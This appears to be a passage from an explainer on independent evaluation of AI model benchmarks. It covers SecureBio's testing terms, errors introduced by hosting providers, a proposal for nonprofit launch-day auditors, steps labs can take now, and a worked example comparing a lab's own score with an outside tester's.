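| Subject | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access | Tests a version as close as possible to the product, asks for another without safety filters, and says in its report if its access was too limited |
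| Money | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and discloses the arrangement |
| Control | Chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions |
| Methods | Reports the tests, harness, tools, settings and period of access |
| Redactions | Lets the lab identify confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable findings |

If SecureBio removes something, it also tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. This is a useful rule for any report with redactions, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main result.

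SecureBio goes beyond the standard in some ways. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest. It adds "canary strings", unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't work out which tasks to train for.

That last practice conflicts with the case for publishing results task by task, which lets others make more precise comparisons. For a test of dangerous knowledge, secrecy is probably worth the loss. The tester can still calculate and publish the paired interval.

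### Outsiders make mistakes too

An outside score can still be wrong. Many testers run open-weight models through hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host affected the score of every model it tested on GPQA Diamond.

Besides the refused requests, empty replies and wrong effort setting described earlier, some hosts cut answers off early or enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. A few answers ran past a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. If a tenth of requests fail and the tester marks these failures as wrong answers, a model that would have scored 80% will score 72%.

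Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Testers are therefore most likely to get bad scores just after a release, when readers most want results. The developer's own service is often the best reference, but it may offer weaker data protection than other hosts, so testers with a secret benchmark may not want to use it.

These faults nearly always lower a score. They could explain part of the one-point gap on GPQA Diamond, although Epoch AI normally fixes such errors before publishing a score.

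Outsiders may also be worse at elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, because they have less time than the lab and know less about the model. OpenAI argued that the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness had hidden much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, and The Decoder read François Chollet's reply as conceding that ARC Prize's test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Testers can also contradict themselves. ARC Prize Foundation says in its policy that the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the semi-private ones, but in its June thread it said it had designed the public games to be easier. Both Opus 4.8 and Sol scored higher on the public games. This matters for the foundation's leak check because, if the public games are easier, a leak of the semi-private ones would narrow the gap between the two scores rather than widen it.

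The same thread reports that Opus 4.8 couldn't finish ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort because requests timed out, so ARC Prize left that score out. But a note on ARC Prize's leaderboard says that the organization marks unfinished tasks as incorrect. Both rules are defensible. Because the same timeouts can lead to no score under one rule and a low score under the other, a lab should be able to find out beforehand which one applies.

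### A proposal to hand over all launch benchmarks

A proposal published in 2026 would have outside organisations run every benchmark that appears in a launch post or system card. A lab would give the auditor access to a nearly final checkpoint at least a week before release and tell it which benchmarks to run. The auditor would use a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the lab wanted its own harness used, the auditor would run the benchmarks both ways and report both scores.

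Different auditors could specialise in subjects such as coding or biology. They would be nonprofits funded by labs, governments and other donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and labs would have no seats on their boards.

The proposal draws on two older industries. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn a top rating, but a Volvo earned one five months later. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. In finance, the United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after another series of scandals, it created a board to oversee company auditors.

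Crash tests are the more natural comparison, since every car faces the same test and Euro NCAP warns people not to compare ratings from different periods. But a lab can change a model on its servers overnight, so the auditor would also have to check the version that customers get. Another difference is that designing a car for a crash test usually makes it safer, while training a model on a benchmark's answers may raise its score without making it better.

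Financial auditors mostly check a company's own records. A benchmark auditor could similarly inspect the lab's log of runs and repeat a random sample of tasks. If a lab claimed 80% and the true figure was 70%, repeating 200 tasks would expose the difference about nine times in ten. That would cost much less than repeating every task, but it wouldn't be precise enough to settle a close ranking.

Cost is the most obvious objection to the full proposal. OpenAI's launch table for Astra had 40 rows. If each run cost $5,000 on average and the auditor tested four models, the total would be $800,000. A leading lab could afford this, and already pays for many of the same runs. A nonprofit such as ARC Prize, which skipped re-tests that would have cost about $40,000, couldn't afford it alone.

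Timing would be difficult too. The developers that Baack and colleagues studied together released a model about every two and a half days in 2025. If each audit took a week, auditors would usually have two or three in progress at once. If a lab is still changing its model, the auditor could test the checkpoint it has, then repeat a sample of tasks on the released model and publish any difference.

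The lab would need to protect its unreleased model, and the auditor may need to protect hidden tasks that it must send to the lab's servers. A contract like ARC Prize's, which forbids the lab to keep the data, would reduce the risk to the tasks but not remove it. An auditor could also run one lab's in-house test on its rivals' models without publishing the tasks, which would make many in-house scores far more informative. The rivals' servers would still receive the tasks, so the lab that wrote them would need its rivals to accept the same contract.

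Auditors' reliance on money from labs would be harder to deal with. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An auditor would then depend less on the company whose model it was testing. But it would still depend on the industry, and if labs controlled the fund, they could favour auditors whose methods suited them. Government or charitable money would help, as would grants that last several years and don't depend on the results.

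The proposal is weakest on incentives. Labs benefit from setting up their own tests, and few would volunteer for a less flattering result. According to the proposal, once one lab agrees to outside testing, its rivals will look bad if they refuse. That might work if the first lab is a leading one, but a lab that expects to come second has little reason to follow. Large customers could apply more pressure by requiring outside results before they sign a contract.

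Outside testing also wouldn't stop selective reporting if labs still chose the benchmarks. It looks more practical for auditors to run the same six core benchmarks for every flagship model and for labs to report any other results themselves, clearly labeled. At the same assumed price, testing four models would cost $120,000 instead of $800,000. Until auditors can do this, labs could agree on a standard method for each public benchmark and jointly publish scores for their current and older models.

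### What a lab can do now

A lab doesn't have to wait for a new institution. It can make an agreement with an existing tester before its next launch.

1. Give the tester the checkpoint that the lab expects to release, at least a week early and preferably longer. Include the recommended settings in writing, so that a poor score doesn't come from a setting the tester didn't know about.
2. Let the tester choose its methods and publish whatever it finds, on a date fixed in advance. The lab can check the report for factual errors and confidential information, but can't block or delay it.
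3. Disclose any payment, free credits or other ties, and don't make payment depend on the score.
4. Ask the tester to repeat at least part of the test on the released model.
5. Print the tester's score beside the lab's own, with the reason for any difference if anyone has found it.

A lab that releases a model's weights should also publish a reference score and the exact settings that produced it. Outsiders can then check whether a hosting provider reproduces that score before they use the provider to run other benchmarks.

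Suppose Lab A has an outside tester produce the results for its row on the coding benchmark. The tester runs both models once on the same 500 tasks, with the same harness and budget. Lab A's model solves 392 tasks, including 21 that Lab B's model does not, and Lab B's solves 386, including 15 that Lab A's does not.

| Who ran the test | Lab A's model | Lab B's model | Lab A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
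| Lab A | 80.0% (400 of 500) | 77.0% (385 of 500) | 3.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.3) |
| Outside tester | 78.4% (392 of 500) | 77.2% (386 of 500) | 1.2 points (95% interval −1.1 to 3.5) |

Lab A's model is ahead in both runs, but its lead in the outside run could easily be due to chance. Lab A should print both rows and change its headline to "Our model scored higher than Lab B's in two tests, by 3.0 points in ours and 1.2 in an independent one."
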